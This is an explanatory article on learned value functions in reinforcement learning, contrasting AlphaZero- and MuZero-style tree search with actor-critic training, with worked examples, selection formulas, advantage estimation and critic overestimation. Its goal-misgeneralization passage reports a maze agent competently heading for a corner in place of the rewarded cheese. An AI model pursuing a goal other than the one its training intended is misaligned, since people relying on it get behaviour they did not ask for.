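# Learned value functions in tree-search agents and in actor-critic agents: when predicting value becomes pursuing it

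## What are value functions, critics and tree search?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Whatever the agent acts on is its environment. Engineers use the method for robots, driving and heating systems, and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used it to build programs that play chess and Go at a superhuman level. Many such agents contain a value function, which predicts how much reward is still to come. Some agents use this prediction every time they choose an action, while others use it only to train the part that acts and run without it once training is finished.

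### Reward, return and value

A simulated mouse stands at a junction in a maze of four cells. A dead end is one step to its left, and a piece of cheese is two steps to its right, past a single cell of corridor. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while every other step earns 0. Researchers use larger, similar mazes as test beds, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the same reward of +1 for collecting the cheese.

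*Reward* is the number that the environment or a trainer gives after an action or at the end of an episode. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward, and it usually counts later rewards for less. If r₁ is the reward after the next step, r₂ the reward after the step that follows, and so on, then the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a mouse that walks straight to the cheese has a return of 0.9, because its reward comes on the second step. A mouse that looks into the dead end first gets to the cheese on the fourth step, for a return of 0.9³, or about 0.73.

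An agent's *policy* gives the probability that it will take each action in each situation. The *state value* V(s) is the average return from situation s onward if the agent follows its policy. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the average return if the agent takes action a in situation s and follows its policy after that. Both values depend on the policy. For example, they can differ between a mouse that always turns right at the junction and one that tosses a coin every time it stands there, even though both behave alike elsewhere, coming back out of the dead end and going on down the corridor.

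| Policy at the junction | V(junction) | Q(junction, right) | Q(junction, left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Coin toss | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

The maze and the cheese are the same in both rows, but the second mouse wastes steps, so the junction is worth less to it. V is the average of the Q values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action.

An agent with Q can choose by taking the action with the highest value. V assigns values only to states, so an agent choosing with V also has to know which state each action leads to.

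Value also differs from reward in that the agent has to estimate it from experience, whereas the environment supplies the reward, so a value function can be wrong. If someone moves the cheese overnight, the reward moves with it, but the agent's value function still reflects the old location. In a game like Go, value is also much harder to determine than reward, which anyone can work out by scoring the finished game. The lecture notes *Deep Learning & Tree Search* set the reward to 0 for every move before the last and then to 1 if Black has won. Without discounting, the value of a position is then the probability that Black wins from it. Nobody can write down that probability for an arbitrary position in the middle of a game, so programmers train a neural network to predict it.

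### An agent with a critic and an agent with a search

The knowledge of where actions lead is what the field calls a model. OpenAI's *Part 2: Kinds of RL Algorithms*, a chapter of its 2018 teaching guide, defines a model as a function that predicts state transitions and rewards. For the mouse a floor plan would do, and for a chess program, the rules of chess. Algorithms that use a model are *model-based*, and those that do not are *model-free*. A model lets an agent look ahead over several options before it commits itself. The cost comes when the agent has to learn the model, since the agent can then exploit the model's errors, doing well by the model and badly in the world. (The label describes the training algorithm. It does not settle what a network trained without a model may have worked out internally.)

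An actor-critic agent is usually model-free. The actor is the policy, a network that takes in the situation and outputs probabilities for the actions. The critic is a value function, most often for V. During training, the actor moves the mouse about the maze while the critic predicts the return from each cell. The training algorithm makes a step more likely in future if it turns out better than the critic predicted, and less likely if it turns out worse. After training, when the agent is deployed, the actor picks actions without the critic. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, use this to give their critic information that the finished agent will never have, such as the internal state of a simulator, while their actor sees only its past observations and actions. Such a critic could not run at deployment without that extra information.

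AlphaZero is the standard example of an agent that searches a tree with a value network. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced this game-playing program. It has one neural network with two outputs, which *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) calls the policy head and the value head. The policy head gives a probability for each move, and the value head estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move, the program simulates many continuations from the current position, favouring moves with a high probability, a high value and few earlier visits. The value head evaluates the position where each simulation stops, called a leaf of the tree, and the search averages these evaluations for each move it is considering. The program then chooses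 its move based on how many visits each one has collected. AlphaZero uses the game's rules, the search and both heads at deployment. In its matches against the champion chess program Stockfish, it had a minute for each move and searched about 80,000 positions a second, so a single move could depend on millions of value predictions.

Whether an agent uses value predictions when it acts depends on which of its parts run at that moment, not on whether it is model-free or model-based. Q-learning, another large family of model-free methods, learns Q and takes the action with the highest predicted value. A model-based agent, meanwhile, can use its model only in training. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) separates decision-time planning, which selects actions, from background planning, which only improves a policy. The paper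 studies MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model, in some versions where the search picks the actions and others where the policy network picks them alone.

### Containing, using and pursuing

Three claims about an agent and its value predictions are easy to confuse but need separate evidence. An agent may *contain* a prediction of value, meaning that expected return is tracked by a number inside it or by a number a researcher could compute from its activity. It may *use* that prediction as its action criterion, the quantity it compares when choosing between actions. And it may *pursue* what the prediction is about as a goal, choosing actions because of where they lead, so that its choices change when the outcome or the route to it changes. For example, finding that a network predicts a high return in some corner of a maze doesn't show that the agent heads for the corner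 because of the prediction, and showing that it does wouldn't establish that the corner is its goal.

A plain test separates the claims. Change the prediction, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the actions change and in what way.

Suppose a researcher changes the predicted value of the dead end in the four-cell maze to 2, which is more than any return the maze allows. If the mouse is a deployed actor and the prediction belongs to a critic still running beside it, the mouse turns right as before, because the system does not act on the critic's prediction.

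Now suppose the mouse acts from a table of Q values, and the researcher writes the 2 into the entry for turning left at the junction. The mouse keeps turning left and coming back, and never gets to the cheese. Here the prediction is clearly the action criterion. But if the same mouse starts in the corridor, next to the cheese, it takes the cheese, because the edit changed only the entry for turning left at the junction and not the entries for the corridor.

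Suppose instead that the mouse searches. It has the floor plan, looks up to two steps ahead, scores each cell it reaches with its value function, and heads for the cell with the best discounted score. If the value function gives the dead end a 2, this mouse turns left at the junction. It also turns back from the corridor when the cheese is one step away, because the dead end's discounted score is 0.9² × 2 = 1.62 and the cheese is worth only 1. If we wall off the direct way into the dead end and give the search a new floor plan with a detour, the mouse takes the detour, provided the search reaches far enough. The Q-table mouse would walk into the wall until further training changed its numbers. Changing one prediction therefore redirects the searching mouse from many starting points and by whatever route is open, as the definition of goal pursuit requires.

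Psychologists have long used a similar test on animals, but they change the value of the outcome because they cannot overwrite a prediction directly. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then removed the lever, let the rats eat pellets freely, and gave some of them injections that caused nausea until those rats refused the pellets. When they returned the lever, now disconnected from the dispenser, the injected rats pressed it less than the others from the start, although pressing had never been followed by sickness. Their pressing therefore depended on its outcome. Adams later compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. Making the pellets unpleasant sharply reduced pressing in the first group but hardly changed it in the second, where it had apparently become a habit. Watching only the original training would not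 have shown this difference, because both groups pressed the lever.

When the test is applied to artificial agents, a null result may just mean that the experimenter picked the wrong change. Adding 0.5 to both Q values at the junction, for example, changes the predictions but not the choice, which depends only on the difference between them. In AlphaZero the two heads share one network, and a change deep inside it can disturb the move probabilities along with the value, so it is cleaner to alter the value output itself. Changing a critic during training does alter the actor, because the critic's predictions are used in the updates, but the mouse described above ignored its critic after training had ended.

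### Why the difference matters

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an actor-critic agent on mazes in which the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese to random places, the agent still navigated competently to the upper right corner and ignored the cheese. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue something other than what the training rewarded. However, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a network that Langosco had trained in this way and reports that it goes to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others.

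Suppose a value function trained on those mazes has come to predict a high return in the upper right corner, wherever the cheese is. If it was the critic for an actor that is now deployed, the mistake does no further harm, because the actor runs without the critic. Any effect it had on the actor happened during training. If it is the value network in a tree search, the mistake steers the agent, and better search may make this worse, because a search that reaches further finds the corner from further away. Someone who wants to know what a search agent will do therefore has good reason to inspect its value network, and may be able to correct the agent by correcting that network. For an actor running alone, inspecting the old critic gives indirect evidence at best, and repairing it changes nothing until someone trains the actor again.

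A search agent uses its value network when choosing actions, while a trained actor can act without its critic. This does not show that the search agent has its value predictions as goals or that the actor has none. The critic helped train the actor, which may have learned its own way of evaluating outcomes. In a search agent, the policy head's probabilities also guide the search, and it is debatable whether such an agent is after the reward, a win or a high value estimate. Researchers also disagree about whether trained agents optimise reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that they do not when trained with model-free policy-gradient methods, which include actor-critic training. The following sections discuss how far an agent's architecture determines whether a value prediction works as a goal, and how much depends on what the networks happen to have learned.

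## How does a tree search turn value predictions into a move?

The searching mouse in the four-cell maze could score every cell within two steps, but a chess program cannot examine every continuation, because each position offers a few dozen moves and each of those leads to a few dozen more. AlphaZero therefore grows its search tree one position at a time. Each simulation follows a single line of play until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. AlphaZero chooses its move based on how often the simulations visited each one, so its action criterion is strictly speaking a count. The value predictions affect that choice by influencing which moves the simulations visit.

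### One simulation, step by step

For every move a from a position s in the tree, the program stores three numbers. N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have taken the move. P(s, a) is the policy prior, the probability that the policy head assigns to the move. Q(s, a) is the average evaluation of the leaves that those simulations reached.

The first step is *selection*. Starting from the current position, called the root, the program follows the move with the highest score

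Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

and does the same in the position that results, and so on down the tree. Q favours moves that have led to good evaluations. The rest of the formula is a bonus for moves that have had little attention. It is proportional to the prior P. N(s), the number of visits to the position itself, raises the bonus as the search goes on, while 1 + N(s, a) cuts it each time a simulation takes the move. The constant c sets the size of the bonus relative to Q. Take c = 1 and a position with 100 visits. An untried move with a prior of 0.05 has a bonus of 0.5. That beats a move with a Q of 0.4, a prior of 0.5 and 80 visits, because the second move's bonus has shrunk to about 0.06.

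Papers count N(s) in slightly different ways. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) adds up the visits to the moves, so every bonus is zero at the first choice and the priors don't affect it. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) adds 1 to that sum, as if the root had a visit of its own, so the first simulation goes to the move with the highest prior.

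*Expansion* and *evaluation* follow when the simulation reaches a position outside the tree. The program adds the position to the tree and runs the network on it once to get priors for its moves and a value v. If the position ends the game, for example by checkmate, AlphaZero uses the true result from the rules (−1, 0 or +1) instead of the network's prediction.

Older Go programs evaluated a leaf by playing fast, random games from it to the end, known as rollouts. This tied their evaluations more closely to real results, because even a badly played rollout ends in a win or a loss under the rules of Go, while a value network only estimates the result. AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, combined rollouts with a value network. Its successor AlphaGo Zero dropped rollouts (Google DeepMind, 2017), and AlphaZero doesn't use them either. OpenSpiel's *AlphaZero*, a documentation page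 for an open-source library of games, describes AlphaZero's search as the older method with a value network in place of the rollouts and a policy network in place of uniform priors.

The last step is *backup*. The program goes back up the line it followed and, at each move, adds 1 to the visit count N, then adds (v − Q)/N to the average value Q. For example, a move that averaged 0.30 over four visits and now receives an evaluation of −0.20 drops to an average of 0.20. In a two-player game, the sign of v flips whenever the turn changes, because a good position for one player is bad for the other.

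An average may look like a poor way to judge a move, because it includes continuations that no sensible player would choose. A small one-player game from Frankston and Howard helps here. Going left is worth 1. Going right leads to a second choice, between −3 and 2. If both options at the second choice count equally, going right is worth −0.5 and left looks better. But AlphaZero's selection rule operates at the second choice too. It soon directs most visits there to the 2, and the average for going right climbs past 1. Silver and colleagues also see an advantage in averaging, since the network's errors tend to cancel over many leaves, whereas the minimax calculation in traditional chess programs can carry the largest error up to the root. (Errors that many leaves share are a harder case.)

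### From visit counts to a move

When the simulations are over, AlphaZero chooses a move using the visit counts at the root. In a match it plays the move with the most visits. In training it needs variety, so it mixes some noise into the root's priors before the search and then draws a move at random in proportion to the counts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) covers both cases with one formula, in which the probability of a move is proportional to N^(1/τ), where N is its visit count and τ is a temperature. If two moves have 3 and 5 visits, the second has a probability of 62.5% at τ = 1 and about 89% at τ = 0.25. As τ approaches zero, the probability of playing the most-visited move approaches 100%.

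Playing the move with the highest Q is risky because that Q may rest on one or two evaluations, so a single overoptimistic leaf could decide the game. The most-visited move is usually safer, since to collect many visits a move usually needs a Q that holds up while the search keeps testing it. The drawback, as Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020) point out in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, is that when a search discovers a promising leaf late, it may need many more simulations before the visit counts reflect it.

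The visit counts also serve as training data. AlphaZero learns by playing against itself with 800 simulations per move. Training then adjusts the value head towards the result of each game and the policy head towards the share of visits each move received, so the priors in a new search reflect what earlier searches preferred. The choice of move therefore depends on value predictions from the current search, through Q, and on those made during training, through the priors they helped shape.

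### A worked example

Suppose a position offers two moves, A with a prior of 0.6 and B with a prior of 0.4. In this example, c = 1, untried moves start at Q = 0, N(s) includes the root's own visit, and ties go to A. To keep the arithmetic short, every simulation through A ends in a leaf worth 0.2 and every simulation through B ends in a leaf worth 0.5, though in a real search each new leaf would have its own value. The table shows the scores of both moves before each of eight simulations, first for this search and then for one in which B's leaves are also worth 0.2.

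| Simulation | A's score (B's leaves 0.5) | B's score | Visit goes to | A's score (B's leaves 0.2) | B's score | Visit goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | A | 0.60 | 0.40 | A |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.57 | A | 0.62 | 0.57 | A |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.69 | B | 0.55 | 0.69 | B |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.90 | B | 0.60 | 0.60 | A (tie) |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.80 | B | 0.54 | 0.65 | B |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.74 | B | 0.57 | 0.53 | A |
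| 7 | 0.73 | 0.71 | A | 0.52 | 0.55 | B |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.73 | B | 0.54 | 0.48 | A |
| **Total visits** | | | **A 3, B 5** | | | **A 5, B 3** |

Before the third simulation, for example, N(s) is 3 and A has two visits, so A scores 0.2 + 0.6 × 1.73 / 3 = 0.55. B has no visits and scores 0.4 × 1.73 = 0.69. The two searches are the same until the fourth simulation, because B's predicted value is not available before then. The first search ends up playing B, and the second plays A. The rules, the priors and A's value are the same in both, so the difference in B's predicted value causes the change in move.

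As noted earlier, adding 0.5 to both Q values doesn't affect an agent that simply takes the higher one, but it can affect a search. Suppose A's leaves are worth 0.7 and B's 1.0, so B is still better by 0.3. A now receives the first five visits, because B's starting value of 0 is well below 0.7, and after eight simulations A leads by 5 visits to 3. B catches up at the tenth simulation and leads from the eleventh. On AlphaZero's scale, starting at 0 means treating an untried move as a draw, so a program that is winning tends to try fewer alternatives than one that is losing.

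### What MuZero changes

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to work out the position after a move, exclude illegal moves and recognise the end of a game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaces the rules inside the tree with learned networks. MuZero still checks which moves are legal at the root, where it can query the real environment.

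MuZero's first network turns recent observations, such as the last 32 frames of an Atari video game, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second network, the dynamics function, takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. A third takes any hidden state and outputs a value and a prior probability for each action. The three are trained together to predict rewards, values and the share of the search's visits that each action receives. A hidden state doesn't have to contain enough information to redraw the board or the screen.

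Atari games give points along the way, so the backup has to include rewards. If a simulation takes l actions from the root, MuZero credits the first of them with

G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(l−1) r_l + γ^l v

where the r's are predicted rewards and v is the predicted value of the leaf. This is bootstrapping: v takes the place of all the rewards beyond the leaf. Suppose that a simulation three actions long has predicted rewards of 0, 10 and 0 and a leaf value of 50. With MuZero's Atari discount of 0.997, G is about 59.5, of which nearly 50 comes from the leaf.

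MuZero's search does not treat the end of a game specially, so it can continue past a checkmate, where the network is trained to keep predicting the same value. MuZero's search therefore uses only predicted rewards and values, whereas AlphaZero's can reach a game's true result. True rewards influence MuZero through training and through what it observes between moves.

MuZero also rescales Q before selection, because a point in one Atari game may mean much less than a point in another. It maps the lowest Q found in the tree so far to 0 and the highest to 1. Adding the same amount to every value then has little effect, unlike in the example above. But if all the values in a tree lie between 0.50 and 0.52, rescaling stretches them over the whole range from 0 to 1, so tiny differences between predictions can affect which moves the search explores.

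### A compromise between priors and values

The selection formula came from trial and adjustment, but Grill and colleagues showed that the visit counts it produces approximate the solution of a well-defined problem. Let y(a) be the share of visits that move a receives. The search approximates the shares that maximise

Σ y(a) Q(a) − λ · KL(P, y)

The first part is the expected Q of a move drawn at random according to the shares. The second is a penalty for departing from the priors. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(a) log(P(a)/y(a)), which is zero when the shares equal the priors and grows as they move apart. The weight λ is roughly c/√N for a search of N simulations, so the penalty shrinks as the search grows. Several model-free methods improve a policy by solving problems of the same kind, called regularised policy optimisation.

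Frankston and Howard give a short derivation. After N simulations, N(s, a) equals y(a) · N. Put this into the selection formula, drop the 1 in the denominator, and the score becomes

Q(a) + λ · P(a) / y(a)

This is also the derivative of the objective with respect to y(a), which means it measures how much the objective gains from a slightly larger share for a. Each simulation therefore visits the move whose share is most worth increasing. The visit lowers that move's bonus, and over time the scores draw together. At the optimum they all equal some number α, which gives

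y(a) = λ · P(a) / (α − Q(a))

with α chosen so that the shares add up to 1.

For moves A and B above, with values of 0.2 and 0.5, the formula gives these shares:

| Simulations | λ | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 53% | 47% |
| 8 | 0.35 | 40% | 60% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 17% | 83% |
| 800 | 0.04 | 7% | 93% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 2% | 98% |

In the worked example, the search gave B five of its eight visits, or 62.5%, close to the 60% in the table. When both moves are worth 0.2, their Q values are equal, so the best shares match the priors, 60% for A and 40% for B, at any size of search. With eight visits, the closest possible split is five for A and three for B.

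This also determines how large a search must be before the values outweigh the priors. With two moves, the shares are equal when B's advantage in value is 2λ(P_A − P_B), where P_A and P_B are the priors. B therefore gets the larger share once N exceeds (2c(P_A − P_B) / advantage)². In the example, where the advantage is 0.3, the formula gives two simulations, although the actual counts lag a little because the search has to try B before it can learn B's value. If the advantage were only 0.02, the search would need more than 400 simulations, and if the priors were also 0.95 and 0.05, it would need more than 8,100. As a search grows, it shifts from mostly following the priors to mostly following the values, and the shift takes longer when the values are closer or the priors more lopsided. With c = 1 and the several million positions per move that AlphaZero searched in its matches, an advantage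 of less than 0.001 would be enough to overturn even priors of 0.95 and 0.05.

This derivation takes the Q values as given, but the search has to collect them, and the priors influence which ones it collects. A move with a tiny prior may go unvisited in a short search. The network then never evaluates the positions that move leads to, so the move gets no benefit even if the network would have rated them highly.

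Grill and colleagues tested the theory by replacing the visit counts in a scaled-down MuZero with the exact solution. The new version used this solution to choose moves, guide the search and train the policy. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, which has up to 18 possible actions, it clearly outperformed the original at 5 simulations per move, and the two scored comparably from about 24 simulations on. At 5 simulations, most of the gain came from changing the policy's training target. One would expect this if counts are a rough approximation, since five visits can represent a distribution over 18 actions only coarsely.

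### Gumbel MuZero and later agents

Danihelka and colleagues addressed the same weakness by changing how the search chooses its final move. In their example, three actions have true values of 0, 0 and 1 and priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An agent that sampled its action from the priors would get 0.2 on average. An agent that uses two simulations to examine the two most probable actions, then takes the better one, gets 0, which is worse than sampling without any search.

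Their agent, Gumbel MuZero, works as follows at the root. It adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each prior and keeps the m actions with the highest sums. This amounts to drawing m different actions at random according to the priors, so an unlikely action sometimes gets a chance. A procedure called Sequential Halving then divides the simulations among the candidates. With 200 simulations and 16 candidates, it gives each about three visits and drops the worse half, gives the remaining eight about six more each, and continues until two are left. From these the agent takes the action with the highest

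g(a) + log P(a) + (50 + N_max) · k · Q(a)

where g(a) is the same random number as before, N_max is the visit count of the most visited action, and k is a constant, 1 for board games and 0.1 for Atari.

Here visit counts affect the choice between actions only by helping to set the weight on Q, which is large from the start. In the worked example, suppose that eight simulations are divided equally between the two moves and that the random numbers are set to zero (as Danihelka and colleagues set them when they evaluated the agent at Go). A's higher prior then gives it a lead of log 0.6 − log 0.4, or about 0.41. B's advantage of 0.3 in value is multiplied by a weight of 54, which adds about 16 to B's score. Any value advantage above 0.008 would be enough for B to be chosen. In Gumbel MuZero, then, even a small search can act mainly on value predictions, provided the priors and the random numbers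 have put the right action among the candidates.

On a 9×9 Go board, MuZero failed to learn when it trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned with 2. With 400 simulations on the full-size board, Gumbel MuZero matched or exceeded MuZero. On the Atari game Beam Rider, where the screen does not show everything the agent needs to know, performance fell when a large k put more weight on Q. Danihelka and colleagues take this to mean that the priors contain useful knowledge when the Q values are only approximate.

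Some agents still choose moves by visit count. Ruas Vaz (2025), in a bachelor's thesis on exploration in MuZero, describes visit counts with a temperature as the agent's standard mechanism. Frankston and Howard's 2026 algorithm, RMCTS, instead distributes simulations according to the priors alone, then works back from the leaves to the root, computing the optimal shares at every position from the formula for y(a). The values directly affect the final comparison but not the exploration. Because the positions to visit are known in advance, RMCTS can evaluate them in large batches, and it often searches a single position more than 40 times faster than AlphaZero's method. In Connect Four, Dots and Boxes and Othello, networks trained with RMCTS reached the same quality in about a third of the time.

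Other recent agents vary the size of the search from one decision to the next. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish et al., 2026) studies games that continue while the agent searches. A small extra network sets the length of each search, partly from the predicted value of the current situation. In Pac-Man, the agent searches for one to four frames, with 32 simulations per frame. It acts on the search result in the last frame and uses its policy network alone in the earlier ones. In a timed version of the board game Hex, the budget ranges from 2 to 128 simulations. Under AlphaZero's selection rule, that range changes the weight of the penalty for leaving the priors by a factor of about eight, so the same agent may follow its priors on one move and its value predictions on the next.

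## What does a critic do during training, and what is left of it afterwards?

A deployed actor runs without its critic, so the critic can influence behaviour only by changing the actor's parameters during training. How strong that influence is, and whether the actor also learns the critic's mistakes, depends on where the critic's predictions enter the update.

### The policy-gradient update

An actor has adjustable parameters θ, which determine the probability π(a|s) of each action a in situation s. After the agent has acted for some number of steps, the training algorithm changes the parameters by the rule

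θ ← θ + η · Σ w_t · ∇ log π(a_t|s_t)

The sum runs over the steps t, and η is a small step size. The gradient ∇ log π(a_t|s_t) is the direction that makes the action taken at step t more likely. The weight w_t sets how far to move in that direction, and a negative weight makes the action less likely instead.

The simplest weight is the return that followed the action. It gives the right update on average, but a noisy one, because the return also depends on luck and on everything the agent did later. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, compare several weights and favour the *advantage*,

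A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

which measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour and comes close to the lowest possible noise. For the coin-tossing mouse at the junction, the advantage is about 0.14 for turning right and −0.14 for turning left, so the update shifts probability to the right. Training algorithms don't know the true advantages, so they estimate them with the help of a critic.

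### Why a wrong baseline does no systematic harm

The mildest use of a critic is to subtract its prediction for the current situation from the return. Any quantity used this way is a baseline. A baseline b(s) that depends only on the situation leaves the expected gradient as it was, because its own contribution averages out to zero:

E[b(s) ∇ log π(a|s)] = b(s) Σ π(a|s) · ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)
= b(s) ∇ Σ π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

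The first line writes out the average over actions, using ∇ log π = ∇π/π. The second line follows because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. The proof doesn't require b(s) to be a good prediction, but b(s) must be the same for every action so that it can be moved outside the sum.

For example, an agent might choose between two actions, with a reward of 1 for the first and 0 for the second. A softmax policy with a single parameter θ picks the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is one half at θ = 0. At that point ∇ log π is 0.5 for the first action and −0.5 for the second. The table shows these gradients multiplied by different weights.

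| Weight | Gradient if the first action is sampled | Gradient if the second is sampled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, baseline 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Reward minus 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reward minus 10 | −4.5 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Critic's prediction in place of the reward, ranked wrongly (0 and 1) | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

A baseline of 0.5, the true value of the situation, removes the noise altogether. A baseline of 10 is far too high, since neither action's reward exceeds 1, yet the average gradient is still 0.25. However, single samples now lie 4.75 from that average, compared with 0.25 when there is no baseline, so the algorithm needs 361 times as many to estimate the gradient equally well. An update based on one try of the better action makes that action less likely, and a short training run could end up with a poor policy as a result. A baseline's errors can therefore affect the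 policy by adding noise, which more data will average away.

In the last row, the critic's prediction replaces the reward, and the critic ranks the worse action above the better one. The average gradient is −0.25, so training makes the worse action more likely. More samples would only make the gradient estimate more reliably negative.

### Bootstrapping lets some of the error through

Most actor-critic methods work somewhere between these extremes, bootstrapping from the critic after some number of real rewards. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the method of Schulman and colleagues, starts from the one-step error

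δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

where r_t is the reward for the action at step t and V is the critic's estimate. This is positive when a step turns out better than the critic predicted. The advantage estimate adds up the errors from step t onward:

Â_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the penalty weight in tree search. At λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the observed return minus V(s_t), so the critic serves only as a baseline. At λ = 0 only δ_t remains, and the critic's prediction for the next situation replaces all later rewards.

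To see how this affects an error in the four-cell maze, suppose the coin-tossing mouse's critic values the dead end at 2 instead of 0.68 and is right everywhere else. The average advantage estimates at the junction are then as follows:

| λ | Turning left | Turning right | Update favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 0.14 | left |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.14 | left |
| 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.14 | right |
| 1 | −0.14 | 0.14 | right |

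Stepping into the dead end produces a large positive δ, because the mouse seems to have arrived somewhere valuable. Stepping out produces a large negative δ. With λ near 1, the second error largely cancels the first, but a small λ discounts the second error. When λ is below about 0.82, the critic's overestimate is enough to train the mouse to turn left. The effect lasts only as long as the overestimate does, and each visit to the dead end gives the critic evidence that its estimate of 2 is too high.

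Schulman and colleagues also interpret their estimator as a form of reward shaping, in which each δ is the reward plus a bonus for moving to a situation of higher predicted value. At λ = 1 the bonuses cancel along the path and cannot change which policy is best. When λ is below 1 they no longer cancel exactly, and if the critic is wrong, training can favour actions because they lead to situations the critic overrates.

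In practice, some bootstrapping often helps. Schulman and colleagues got their best results with λ between 0.92 and 0.99 on a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, and between 0.96 and 0.99 for a simulated two-legged robot. They found the bias too large with λ = 0. They regard bias as more dangerous than noise because it can lead training to a poor policy even with unlimited data.

### Actors trained to maximise their critic

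Some algorithms give the critic a much larger part. If actions are continuous, such as the torques on a robot's joints, a program cannot list them all and take the one with the highest Q. The deterministic policy gradient instead trains an actor, which outputs a single action π(s), to do the maximising:

∇J = E[∇_a Q(s, a) · ∇_θ π(s)], evaluated at a = π(s)

The first factor is the change to the action that would raise the critic's Q fastest. The second converts it into a change to the actor's parameters. The formula contains no reward, so rewards affect the actor only by training the critic.

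When an actor is trained to maximise the critic's estimate, the critic's errors affect the policy directly, and the actor tends to favour actions that the critic overrates. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) proves a version of this by comparing two small policy updates of equal size, one along the gradient of the learned Q and one along the gradient of the true Q. The learned Q rates the first updated policy at least as highly as the second, although the second has at least as high a true value. So unless the critic underestimates the second policy on average, it will overestimate the first, which is the one that training produces. This can start a feedback loop in which the critic overrates a bad action, the actor takes it more often, and the inflated estimate feeds into the critic's own training targets.

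"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" tests whether the critic overestimates value in DDPG, a deep-learning actor-critic algorithm, on two simulated robots, one that walks and one that hops. The critic's estimates, averaged over 10,000 situations, were clearly higher than the average return from 1,000 episodes. The paper's own algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower prediction to set the training target. It also updates the actor less often than the critics. Taking the lower prediction may make the estimates too low, but the paper considers this the safer error because the actor avoids underrated actions, so training spreads the mistake less readily.

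*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method of the same name, which rewards the actor for keeping its choices varied as well as for high returns. It moves the policy towards probabilities proportional to e^Q(s, a). In the two-action example, the better action would get a probability of 73% with a correct critic and 27% with the critic that has the wrong ranking.

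Haarnoja and colleagues point out that DDPG can also be seen as approximate Q-learning. Its actor learns to output the action with the highest predicted value without searching over actions. After training, the actor is no longer updated using the critic, so correcting or corrupting the critic would not change what the actor does.

### What remains after deletion

Deleting the critic after training doesn't change the actor's action probabilities, whichever role the critic had. If training updates the two-action policy once, using the average gradient and a step size of 1, the better action ends up with a probability of 56% under either baseline, or 44% if the critic with the wrong ranking replaced the reward. These probabilities depend only on θ, so deleting the critic cannot show how much it shaped the actor.

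More can remain if the actor and critic share layers, as AlphaZero's two heads do. The shared layers turn the observation into features, and during training the critic's prediction error changes these layers as well as the value output. Removing the value output afterwards leaves the shared layers in place, so the policy may rely on features that developed because they helped to predict return. This can happen even when the critic is only a baseline, because the proof above covers only the policy gradient, and the value loss adds a second gradient to the shared layers.

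Researchers have disagreed about whether it helps for the policy and the critic to share a network. Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, observed that the policy and value objectives can interfere with each other, but that features learned for predicting value can help the policy. Their algorithm keeps separate networks and alternates between two phases. The first trains the policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard actor-critic method that limits how far each round of updates moves the action probabilities. The second trains an extra value output on the policy network, with a penalty for changing the policy's behaviour. The agent never uses this output's predictions, which are trained only to improve the policy's features. On Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, the algorithm needed less experience than PPO in nearly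 every game.

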